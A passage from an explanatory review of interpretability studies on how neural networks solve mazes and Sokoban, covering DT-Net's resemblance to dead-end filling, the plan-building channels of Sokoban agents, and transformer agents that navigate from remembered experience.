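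- In part of the training, the network runs for a random number of repetitions, and training then rewards it only for what it achieves in a random number of further ones. This discourages habits tied to a particular repetition, such as doing something only on the fifth.

With both changes, the networks solved an average of 97% of mazes measuring 59 by 59 tiles. Without the change in training they solved 83%, and without the repeated picture they failed completely. DT-Net also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201 tiles, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. A network that had memorised patterns from small mazes would be unlikely to do this well, so DT-Net probably learned a procedure that works at any size.

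### Marks that spread from the dead ends

In February 2023, a researcher trained a copy of this network and plotted its output after each of 40 repetitions on a maze of 33 by 33 tiles. The exercise led to later research on networks that play Sokoban. From the plots, the researcher inferred roughly this procedure:

1. Mark the start and the goal as "route" and every other dead end as "blocked".
2. Spread each mark along its corridor.
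3. At a junction, wait until all the passages but one have a mark.
4. If any of those marks is "route", mark the junction "route". Otherwise mark it "blocked". Then carry on into the remaining passage.

In a perfect maze, the wait at a junction always ends, because the maze is a tree and the marks spread inwards from the tips of its branches.

Suppose the start is two steps from a junction, and the goal is eight steps from the junction along another passage. The third passage leads two steps to a fork, which has a dead end two steps away on one side and another four steps away on the other. If marks move one tile per round, the maze fills in like this:

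| Round | What the network marks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start and goal "route"; both dead ends "blocked" |
| 1 | One more tile from each of the four; the start's mark is now next to the junction and the short dead end's mark is next to the fork, so both have to wait |
| 2 | One more tile from the goal and one from the long dead end |
| 3 | The long dead end's mark is now next to the fork too; the goal's mark moves on, in this round and every later one |
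| 4 | The fork becomes "blocked", because both of its branches are |
| 5 | The tile between the fork and the junction becomes "blocked" |
| 6 | The junction becomes "route", because the start's side is "route" and the fork's side is "blocked" |
| 7 | The last tile between the junction and the goal's mark becomes "route" |

The "blocked" marks appear on exactly the tiles that dead-end filling would turn into wall, and in the same order. The researcher recognised the rule only afterwards, from reading about maze-solving algorithms. tilmanr and colleagues describe a similar network's method in almost the same way a textbook describes the rule.

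The marking procedure can't be quite right as written. If the marks from the start and the goal both reach a junction before its dead-end branch is settled, step 4 would carry "route" into the dead end. DT-Net solves mazes where this must happen often, so it avoids the mistake somehow. The procedure is a good hypothesis, but it was inferred from one copy's output on one maze and needed testing on mazes where dead-end filling and other methods give different answers.

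### Loops that stay in the picture

Knutson and colleagues first confirmed that DT-Net handles larger mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 perfect mazes they tested at each of ten sizes, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99 tiles. But this is almost no evidence of which rule it uses, because every correct method produces the same route in a perfect maze.

They then added loops to perfect mazes by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with probability p. A 9 by 9 maze has 16 such walls, so it stays free of loops with probability (1 − p)¹⁶.

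Dead-end filling never removes a loop. An exact dead-end filler would therefore solve only 44% of 9 by 9 mazes at p = 0.05, 19% at p = 0.1 and 3% at p = 0.2, while a shortest-path search would solve all of them.

DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as p rose above zero, and running it for more than 30 repetitions didn't help. More time would have helped a slow search but not dead-end filling, which has nothing left to fill once only loops and routes remain.

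DT-Net's output pictures are better evidence of dead-end filling than its falling accuracy, since many networks do badly on unfamiliar mazes. DT-Net left the loops in its answer, as dead-end filling does. Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with the network's on 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong.

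A network can fail on a looped maze in a huge number of ways, such as dropping part of the route, breaking the loop in the wrong place, or painting scattered tiles. If its wrong output exactly matches what dead-end filling would produce, in maze after maze, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Failures that the network and the rule share are therefore much stronger evidence than shared successes, which any working method would produce.

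The 98.8% covers both perfect mazes and looped ones, so some of the agreement comes from mazes that can't be used to tell the rules apart. This probably matters little, because the two pictures differed in only about 1,700 of the 143,000 mazes. Even if only half of the mazes had loops, and all the differences were in that half, the agreement on looped mazes would still be 97.6%.

### Starts with more than one way out

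DT-Net matches dead-end filling less well when the start is moved. Dead-end filling never fills the start, so in a perfect maze it works wherever the start is. According to Knutson and colleagues, DT-Net trained only on mazes whose start was at a dead end. When they let the start be any cell, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%.

The true effect is larger, because some of the randomly placed starts were still dead ends. If one start in five was a dead end, and the network solved all of those mazes, it solved only 65% of the others. Accuracy fell as the number of neighbours around the start increased.

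In a perfect maze, every failure of this kind counts as a disagreement with dead-end filling, so the 143,000 mazes used for the 98.8% figure can't have included many that start at a junction. Knutson and colleagues limit their claim to mazes whose start is a dead end. This qualification is easy to miss because they give the percentage in their introduction without it.

Many of the mistakes were at the start or right next to it, and the share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes. If the network had a small chance of going wrong at every junction, it would have failed much more often in larger mazes. The failures seem to come from how it processes the start.

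One possible reason is that in training the start had a single neighbour, which was always on the route. The network could have learned that any open tile beside the start belongs to the route. If the start is at a junction, this rule would add a wrong tile for every extra passage. The marking procedure from the 2023 plots has the same weakness, because it spreads "route" from the start in every direction. It may therefore describe DT-Net better than textbook dead-end filling does.

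This explanation is incomplete. Some of the failed answers were missing large pieces of the correct route. DT-Net also solved most mazes with such a start, and a network that always made this mistake would solve none of them.

Swapping the start and the goal would be a good test. Dead-end filling marks the same path after the swap. If only the start had to be at a dead end in training, many training mazes should have had the goal at a junction. So if the fault is specific to the start, DT-Net should solve a maze with the start at a dead end and the goal at a junction, even if it fails on the same maze with the two swapped.

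There is some doubt about where the training mazes started and ended. Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, describes the start and end cells as chosen at random and doesn't mention dead ends. But starts at junctions were probably uncommon in training, because the network often fails on 9 by 9 mazes that start at junctions, even though it was trained on that size, and makes no mistakes on other 9 by 9 mazes.

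Whatever the cause, DT-Net often fails on mazes like these that dead-end filling solves, so the network isn't carrying out the general rule. That conclusion holds however many failures the two share on looped mazes. The start test limits the claim to mazes like those in training, where the start is at a dead end. For those mazes, there is still strong evidence that the network does something very close to dead-end filling.

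### Marks that the network can undo

The comparisons so far concern only the final output. Bansal and colleagues also changed their networks' activity partway through solving mazes of 13 by 13 tiles. They wanted to know whether the networks would recover, but the results also bear on which rule the networks use.

In one experiment, they let a network solve a maze, set all the activity in its block to zero after 50 repetitions, and let it continue. It solved the maze again. In another, also after 50 repetitions, they replaced the activity with activity from a different maze. The network still received the picture of the original maze at every repetition, and its answer returned to the solution for that maze.

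Textbook dead-end filling couldn't recover from the second change because it never reopens a tile it has filled. If the activity from the other maze included marks for filled tiles, some of them would permanently block the correct route. DT-Net must be able to revise its marks by checking them against the picture.

One version of the rule corrects itself. Each tile keeps a separate mark for every open direction, recording whether the start or the goal lies that way. At each round, the tile recomputes these marks from the picture and from the marks of the tiles further along. In a perfect maze, any number of wrong marks will disappear, starting at the dead ends and moving inwards. A network using this version then paints the start, the goal, and every tile that has the start or the goal in at least two directions.

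In a maze with loops, these marks travel round each loop and arrive from both sides, so the loop stays in the picture, just as in dead-end filling. Identical pictures, even wrong ones, can therefore come from procedures that store different things. Nobody has shown that DT-Net works this way. This procedure would also solve mazes with the start at a junction, so DT-Net doesn't follow it exactly either.

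The recovery makes swapping experiments harder in this network. If a researcher pastes in a "blocked" mark once, the network may erase it before it affects the route. The researcher would have to repeat the change at every step or measure its effect immediately. For example, the researcher could hold a single tile on the route at "blocked" and see whether the network erases the corridor behind it, tile by tile, as it would a dead end. This would test what causes the network's answer more directly than any comparison of finished pictures.

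Knutson and colleagues found another difference from the textbook rule. Dead-end filling stops when no dead ends are left, but DT-Net's activity usually never settles. After more than 3,000 repetitions, it was alternating between two states in 79 of 100 mazes at 9 by 9 tiles, and in 88 to 100 of 100 at the larger sizes reported. The painted route was still correct. The alternation is weak evidence against dead-end filling because it may be a side effect that doesn't affect the final layers' output, but it shows that the activity contains more than a list of filled tiles.

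### A second network and different training mazes

Knutson and colleagues ran the same tests on PI-Net, a network that Anil and colleagues built in 2022. It is the same size as DT-Net, with about 780,000 parameters, and was trained on the same mazes. It uses a numerical solver to search for a state that its block leaves unchanged, rather than repeating the block a fixed number of times. During training, it started from a random state half of the time so that its answer would not depend on the starting state.

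| Test | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect mazes, start at a dead end | Solved all, up to 99 by 99 tiles | Perfect at 9 by 9, worse above 59 by 59 |
| 9 by 9 mazes, start at any cell | 72% | 94% |
| Mazes with loops | Leaves the loops in | Leaves most of the loops in, with some pieces missing |
| Exact agreement with dead-end filling | 98.8% | Low |

PI-Net's agreement is low partly because a whole picture counts as different if even one piece of a loop is missing. Knutson and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that PI-Net had also learned something like dead-end filling, but less successfully. That is plausible, but they judged similarity by eye, and a different method could also leave out pieces of loops.

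PI-Net's results also depend heavily on the solver. PI-Net failed on every maze of 49 by 49 tiles when one of the solver's settings was 40, apparently the original value. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000 for their tests. A failure on large mazes can therefore come from the solver rather than from the rule the network learned.

Both networks were trained on perfect mazes, which have no loops, so training never rewarded removing them. The networks were meant to find the shortest route, but in a perfect maze this is the same path that remains after filling the dead ends. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failure to remove loops may be goal misgeneralisation, as with the mouse that headed for the top-right corner, and that the networks perhaps learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training mazes.

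The training mazes don't fully determine whether a network leaves loops in the picture, as DT-Net does. Knutson and colleagues also trained their own network, IT-Net, a simpler relative of PI-Net. Even when its training mazes had no loops, it solved looped mazes better than the other designs did. In one example it painted a single shortest path, and in another it painted a valid path of length 11 where the shortest was 8.

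To see whether more varied training would help, they trained new copies of DT-Net and IT-Net on 9 by 9 mazes with different values of p. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 dramatically improved accuracy across all the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. At p = 0.01, only about 15% of 9 by 9 mazes contain a loop. Such a large improvement from so few mazes with loops is surprising, even though some improvement was bound to happen because most of the test mazes had loops.

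Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, takes the jump as a sign that the network had switched to emulating a different algorithm. The later paper by Knutson and colleagues treats this only as a possibility. That caution seems right, because as the share of loops in training grew, the networks solved more mazes overall but did worse on mazes larger than those they had trained on. A network that had switched to breadth-first search, or to any other complete method, should have solved the larger mazes too.

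It is also harder to tell what algorithm the retrained networks use. The original DT-Net made the same mistake so regularly that one could identify the rule behind it. The retrained networks make fewer mistakes, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in those mistakes that would point to an algorithm.

Their answer to whether such networks learn a maze-solving algorithm is "partially". One network approximately learned dead-end filling, but they found no clear-cut case among the many others they trained. In a summary from January 2026, Knutson and colleagues write only that at least one network "may have learned" dead-end filling as a heuristic. This wording is more cautious than it needs to be for the original DT-Net on mazes that start at a dead end.

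## Agents that plan ahead in the box-pushing game Sokoban

The best evidence that a reward-trained agent plans a route before taking it comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small walled grid. Two groups of researchers have read planned moves from such an agent's memory and edited them, and the agent then often followed the edited plan.

### Moves that can't be undone

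The usual research version has a board of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent steps up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The agent can't pull a box or push two at once. It earns reward for each box on a target and a larger reward for finishing the level, and it gets a small penalty for every step.

A box in a corner can never leave it, so one bad push can lose the level. Wall following and Trémaux's rules both rely on walking back out of a wrong branch, but a wrong push often can't be undone. Wall following also doesn't specify which box belongs on which target.

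Breadth-first search would work if it numbered whole arrangements of the board instead of squares. But four boxes can be placed on an empty board in 635,376 ways, each leaving 60 squares for the agent, which makes about 38 million arrangements. Walls reduce that number, but it is still far too large for a small network to go through one by one before each move.

### An agent with no planning procedure built in

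Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. It is a recurrent network of three convolutional layers, and its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 channels per layer. The network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers before every move.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A network designed to imitate a classical planning method solved 56%.

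Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, testing whether the agent could handle new levels, learn from a small set of levels, and improve when given extra time to think. In a "thinking step", the agent sees the same board again and its chosen move is not carried out. The agent did well on all three tests, but they don't show what it does with the extra time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. They found that the agent gives itself time to think by walking in circles before it pushes anything. Its plan, as read by probes, changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. In a later talk, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that half of the loops began by the fourth step of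 a level. Anyone judging the agent by its path alone would probably count the loops as mistakes.

### Reading the planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another agent of this design, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it stores its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to read two things about each square:

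- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so, from which direction it will come next time
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so, in which direction the next one will go

Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe finds. For box pushes, the probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in all four directions. Probes given the picture of the same square scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth.

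That baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the picture contains almost no information about the future. When both kinds of probe received a 3-by-3 patch of squares, the memory probes scored about 0.94 and the picture probes about 0.41. Probe scores also rose over the first 50 million steps of training, so the network's design alone doesn't account for the information.

The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its next ten actions as an ordered list. Probes for "the action in n steps" took a whole layer's memory as input and had 64 times as many parameters, but they did only a little better than probes on the picture. The plan is more like arrows on the board. Where two planned routes cross, the arrows don't show which one the agent will take first.

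### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues drew the arrows after each tick. In some levels the arrows grew from a box towards a target, in others they grew from a target back towards a box, and often several routes grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet. The drawings come from a few handmade levels for each pattern, so they show that the patterns occur but not how often.

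In some drawings, the agent also corrects its plan. When the arrows led two boxes to the same target, one of the routes later switched to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows formed a route around it. Arrows linking boxes to targets also appeared on boards with no agent. In some of these levels the plan later vanished, and nobody knows why.

A test with corridors gives firmer evidence of a search that takes time. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target in the entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing the nearer box onto its target is the obvious first move, but it blocks the corridor for good. Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them. It needed none for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6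 (misprinted as 4 in the paper's text), two for 10 and three for 14.

So each thinking step, or three ticks, let the agent handle about four more squares of corridor. A search that works back from the far end would take longer in longer corridors, unlike a learned habit of keeping corridors clear, and the arrows did grow back from the far end during the thinking steps.

### Making the agent follow another plan

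To test whether the arrows control the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short path or route.

They then edited its memory using the directions that the probes had found. On every square of the short route they added the pattern for "never", and on the first square of the long route they added the pattern for the direction that leads along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size:

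| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with a spread of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's path. The box edit in the third layer is the most convincing result because the random patterns almost never worked there.

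The researchers marked only one square of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. In the examples they drew, the arrows followed the whole long route after four steps, so the edit changed the plan and not just the next move.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of another 200 levels with a corridor that it must not block. Writing in a single arrow, such as one for stepping into the corridor, let it solve many of them. The edit apparently supplied a result that the agent would otherwise have needed extra ticks to compute.

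### Channels and kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, published at ICLR 2026) explains how the network builds the arrows. The researchers returned to the agent from the 2024 study, which has about 1.3 million parameters, and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of the agent's 96 memory channels, 59 hold planned moves. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

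Some of these path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the later push moves to a short-term channel.

The plan grows through the network's kernels, the small filters in its convolutional layers. Four processes matter:

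- **Extension.** If a "push right" channel is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, which lengthens the route forwards. Another activates it on the square to the left, which lengthens the route backwards from a target.
- **Turning.** Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
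- **Withdrawal.** Walls put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels spread these values too, and so erase a blocked route from its far end.
- **Competition.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, until only the strongest stays active.

### One plan from start to finish

Taufeeque and colleagues followed a plan through a level of 20 by 20 squares with one box and one target, where the obvious route is blocked:

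1. The network's first layers activate path channels on a few squares around the box and the target.
2. The extension kernels lengthen the route at both ends. The part that starts at the target grows upwards in a "push down" channel, because a box coming from above would have to be pushed down.
3. This part reaches a junction, where it can continue upwards or turn left into a "push right" channel. The kernel for going straight has larger weights, so "push down" becomes stronger and suppresses "push right".
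4. The route continues upwards, turns at a wall, and runs into a second wall by the fifth step.
5. The second wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the failed branch towards the junction.
6. "Push down" weakens at the junction, and "push right" can now become active there. The route grows along the other branch and meets the part coming from the box. By the ninth step, the correct route is in place.

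To carry out a plan like this, the network has to turn the box's route into moves for the agent. Other kernels copy the route into channels for the agent's own path, shifted by one square so that the agent stands behind the box. Another set of channels picks out the move planned for the agent's current square. After each move, the new picture cancels the completed part of the plan.

### Tests of the mechanism

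To test the withdrawal step, the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then failed to drop the bad branch and drew a route through the wall. They repeated the change in cases, taken from 512 levels, where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The change kept the move active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also come from the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

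The researchers tested the competition between routes in a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps only the slightly stronger one remained. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

Another test removed what the channels carried over from earlier but let the network recompute them from the current picture. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but doing the same to a random 37 path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3 points.

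The researchers also edited the channels directly in 10,000 situations, trying to make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as a success if any of the alternative actions worked:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Planned box pushes | 86.3% |
| Planned agent moves | 53.2% |

The two highest figures are the least informative about planning, because those channels sit right before the output, so changing them is almost the same as changing the action itself. The 86.3% is more informative. The 2024 study, using probes, had reached 82.5% for box pushes and only 20.7% for the agent's own moves. The score for agent moves may still be low because these channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included situations when it was.

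Knowing the mechanism also led to a successful repair. On boards much larger than those in training, the planned route faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve a 40-by-40 version of the level above. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix the plan goes round in a loop at that strength.) Scaling up all the network's weights didn't work as well. The repair's success supports the description of the extension kernels.

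### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes saves steps by leaving one box halfway, pushing another, and coming back, and they can't explain how it decides to do this. Moving the agent one square, or slightly altering an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason.

The clear "copy this move one square on" pattern comes from averaging many kernels, and most of the individual kernels the researchers show for downward pushes don't match it exactly. They found similar averaged patterns in four other networks of the same design, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

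A stricter test would be to write the four processes as a program and compare its routes with the network's, as Knutson and colleagues did with dead-end filling. The most useful levels would be those where the network takes a poor route or fails. The Sokoban paper doesn't report such a comparison.

Both groups mostly studied one architecture, whose memory has a position for each square of the board, which suits this way of planning. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of similar planning in a network of 24 blocks with no memory. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth. The network that steers a mouse to cheese also has no memory, so it could in principle build a route this way in a single pass through its layers.

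### How close this is to breadth-first search

Like breadth-first search, the network extends routes step by step through neighbouring free squares, and it needs more time for longer routes. On the 20-by-20 board, the plan grew 7 to 10 squares from each end during the first four steps, or a little under one square per tick. Searching from both ends is a standard way to speed up breadth-first search.

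But breadth-first search numbers every square by its distance from the start, and nobody has found such numbers in the network. The network has only a strength for each planned move, which according to Taufeeque and colleagues doesn't reflect the length of the route. Breadth-first search also never has to erase anything, since it ignores branches that lead nowhere. The network erases a failed branch from its closed end back to the junction, which is closer to dead-end filling, although it erases only branches that its plan has entered.

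The routes are usually short because a shorter route tends to connect first and then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two routes to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both into the network's memory, each with its last two squares missing. Both routes reached the target, and the network kept the longer one because the activity in its final stretch was stronger. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

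The network therefore doesn't compare the lengths of finished routes. Without such interference, the longer route would normally have connected later and not been chosen. But even in ordinary play, the network may not choose a shortest route, because the preference for going straight or a small difference in strength can decide between routes that connect at about the same time.

Once the agent has planned a full route, that plan can also keep it from switching to a better one. Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shortcut while the agent was acting on a plan. The agent switched to the shortcut in three of their five examples and kept its original plan in the other two. A breadth-first search rerun before each move would have found the shortcut every time.

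These differences affect whether the mechanism counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search, meaning that it doesn't generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. They found no stored value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time didn't track the number of positions examined by A*, a shortest-path search that tries promising positions first.

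A year later, after finding the competition between routes, they described the network as a real example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. They treated the strength of a planned move as a rough measure of value. The network searches in a loose sense, because it generates, compares and eliminates routes, but it doesn't compare finished plans by how good they are, as search in the strict sense would require.

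### Mazes with opening and closing doors

Dang and Rawlinson (2025) argue in *HRM-Agent* that their agent plans, mainly on the basis of its behaviour. They used reward to train a network of about 540,000 parameters. The network is based on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the design with two internal states that Rodrigues and Kang examined on fixed mazes. The agent sees the whole maze at every step.

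One environment had four rooms joined by four doorways, with one doorway closed at any time. At every step there was a 5% chance that the closed doorway would be chosen afresh. The other environment was a regular grid of permanent walls, with 10 more walls and 5 doors placed at random in each episode. Each door had a 5% chance of opening or closing at every step.

The agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes in both environments, and its average route was close to the theoretical optimum of about 10 steps. Dang and Rawlinson infer that it must plan, because simple heuristics wouldn't get it to the goal so quickly.

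The short routes rule out simple strategies such as wall following and random turning, which ignore where the goal is and so couldn't average close to the shortest possible route. But the researchers didn't run any heuristic in these mazes, so they can't say how well a rule that uses the goal's position would do.

In the four rooms, the agent could have memorised the best move for each situation. The picture has 121 tiles, so there are at most 121 × 120 × 4 = 58,080 combinations of agent position, goal and closed doorway. Dang and Rawlinson recognised this problem and added the random mazes to make memorising impractical.

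The random mazes may still be easy for a heuristic. If the picture is 11 by 11 tiles with a border, and the permanent walls are single tiles with one-tile gaps, there are 40 gaps that a wall or door could fill. The random walls and doors block at most 15 of them. Such a maze has loops, often with several short routes to the goal, so an agent that steps towards the goal and goes round whatever is in the way might rarely lose much time. Running that rule in the same mazes would show how well it does.

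Dang and Rawlinson also compared the internal states of two versions of the agent, one that carried its states over from one step to the next and one that reset them. The carried-over states started closer to their final values, and they changed more when a door had just opened or closed. The researchers take this as evidence that the states contain a path to the goal, which the agent reuses.

The same pattern would appear if the states contained only a map of the open doors or the direction of the next move. The picture changes little between steps, so almost anything computed from it would also change little. The version with reset states reached the goal about as often, so the agent doesn't need a stored plan to do well in these mazes.

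A better test would close doors that are not on the agent's route. A stored path should change when a door closes across it and stay nearly the same when a door closes elsewhere, but a map of the doors should change in both cases. Dang and Rawlinson note that they didn't separate these two kinds of change. Researchers could then probe for the agent's future direction on each tile and make edits like those in Sokoban to test whether the agent uses a stored path to choose its moves.

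## Transformers that navigate from remembered experience

A recurrent agent has a single memory state, while a transformer agent keeps a separate entry for each past step. The transformer agent chooses an action using attention, which compares its current situation with every entry and draws mostly on the entries that match best. It can therefore use information from a single step long ago without carrying it through every step since.

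### Learning a new maze from a record

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained transformer agents to find a reward in environments they had never seen. The agent receives a record of a random walk through the new environment. Each entry gives a location, the action taken there, the next location and any reward. A final entry, the query, gives only the agent's current location, and the network must choose the next action. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it can learn about the environment only from the record.

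The researchers didn't train the network by reward. They showed it the best action for each query, and it learned to imitate those actions. They trained separate three-layer networks for two kinds of environment:

- an open grid of 5 by 5 squares, with no inner walls
- tree mazes of up to seven levels, where the agent can go to the left child, to the right child, or back to the parent, which is one step closer to the root

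The agent sees each place as a list of ten numbers. The researchers generated new lists for every environment, so the agent can't recognise places from training. They tested it on the full tree of 127 places, which they had left out of the training set. This maze has the same layout as the mouse labyrinth, and the random walker imitated the turning habits of the mice.

In the open grid, the agent did nearly as well as possible after the walker had found the reward once. In the tree mazes, it needed a few rewards to do that well. Fang and Rajan compared the agent with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action at each place. The Q-learners trained on the same record until their values stopped changing, but did worse overall.

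As the researchers acknowledge, this comparison mostly measures the benefit of having trained on similar mazes. In the tree mazes, a simple table of values did about as well as the transformer when starting from places the walker had visited before finding a reward. The table did worse than the transformer when starting from places the walker had visited only after its last reward, because the recorded steps there all lead away from the goal and no value spreads back along them. The transformer had learned in training that a step can be reversed.

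### Tests for values and for planning

Fang and Rajan first tested whether the agent computes the value of its current location. They trained linear probes to read γᵈ from the query's activity, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ is a number below 1.

In the open grid the probes were accurate, but even more so when d was the straight-line distance. The agent can't move diagonally, so that would be the wrong quantity for choosing moves, and the probes had probably picked up the agent's position instead. In the tree mazes the probes worked only within two or three steps of the goal, though the agent can start up to 12 steps away.

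The researchers then tested whether the agent plans a route when it chooses an action, which they reasoned would require retrieving the places between itself and the goal. The entries that most influenced its choice were those near its own location and those near the goal, while the entries in between had little or no influence. The agent also still chose correctly when the researchers blocked the query from reading any entry about a given place along the route, one layer at a time.

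They concluded that the agent uses neither values nor route planning. However, the evidence against planning covers only the moment of choice. The network could still work out a route while processing the record, where each entry can draw on earlier ones. The strategy that Fang and Rajan propose for tree mazes does roughly that.

### A tagged path through a small tree

In a tree maze, going to the parent is the right move from almost everywhere. Only the places on the path from the root down to the goal require a left or right, and the full tree has just 6 of them. An agent that climbs until it meets this path, and then follows it down, always takes the shortest route. The proposed strategy is:

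1. Link the recorded steps backwards from the goal to the root, and tag the entries that lie on this path.
2. At each move, look for a tagged entry that involves the current place.
3. If there is one, take the action it contains or implies. Otherwise go to the parent.

Suppose root A has B on its left and C on its right. B leads to D and E, C leads to F and G, and the goal is at E. The walker leaves this record:

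| Step | Move | On the path between A and E? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to C (right) | No |
| 2 | C to G (right) | No |
| 3 | G to C (parent) | No |
| 4 | C to A (parent) | No |
| 5 | A to B (left) | Yes |
| 6 | B to E (right), reward | Yes |
| 7 | E to B (parent) | Yes |
| 8 | B to A (parent) | Yes |

An agent starting at G finds no tagged entry and goes to C, where it again finds none and goes to A. At A it finds step 8. The reverse of that step is a left turn, so it goes left to B. At B, step 6 leads it right, to the goal. The route takes four moves, the fewest possible.

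Reversing steps matters because each entry can use information only from earlier entries. When the network processes step 5, the reward hasn't appeared yet, so the network can't tag that step. The walker's steps on the way back come after the reward, so the network can tag those instead.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the rewards from the record, the agent nearly always went to the parent, except at the root, which has none. When they let the query in the last layer read only entries about the current place, the agent's choices on the path were as good as before. The choices were also as good when the researchers let it read only entries for steps along the path, in either direction, but got worse when they let it read only entries for steps off the path.

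Probes could also read from each entry whether it lay on the path and which action would reverse it. Whether an entry lay on the path became readable in early layers for the entries closest to the goal and farthest from it, and only in later layers for those in between. Fang and Rajan take this to mean that the tags spread outwards from the goal. The farthest entries are easy to classify for a different reason. The whole path is only six steps long, so anything farther away can't be on it.

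The researchers did not try changing a tag. Adding the "on the path" pattern to entries from a wrong branch should make the agent turn into that branch. They also analysed only the best network from several training runs for each task, so other runs may have produced other strategies.

Of the classical rules, Trémaux's is the most similar to this strategy. When a Trémaux walker reaches the goal of a perfect maze, the passages it has walked exactly once form the direct route from the start. But the transformer tags its path using a record made by someone else, and it relies on an action that always leads towards the root. The strategy wouldn't work unchanged in an ordinary maze, which has no such action.

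The network for the open grid seems to use a simpler method, working out positions from the record, calculating the angle from its own position to the goal, and moving in that direction. Probes could read both quantities by the second layer, and blocking entries near the agent or the goal at that layer made its choices worse. This method also explains why, when the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took the shortest one in over 60% of tests, against 2% by chance. Moving towards the goal always works in this grid because there are no inner walls to detour around, but it would fail in the bent T-maze.

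### Transformers that store a map of connections

Other transformers receive a full description of a maze and write out the route. tilmanr and colleagues had planned to look for search inside these networks. Later work from the same circle looked first for an internal map of the maze.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues compared a network trained to solve mazes with one trained only to follow paths without forks in *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. In the maze solver, linear probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from the activity at a single position in the text after two layers. The path follower had no such map. This suggests that a network builds a map only when the task requires one, though the path follower also had only 1.2 million parameters, compared with the maze solver's 9.6 million. According to *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving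 Transformers*, the map formed during training just as performance on new mazes rose sharply.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues showed that such a map affects the route. They studied two six-layer networks that solved about 95% of small perfect mazes. The input lists the connections between cells in random order, with a semicolon after each. In the first layer, some attention heads copy information from the two cells just before each semicolon to the semicolon's position, which then holds the whole connection for later layers to use.

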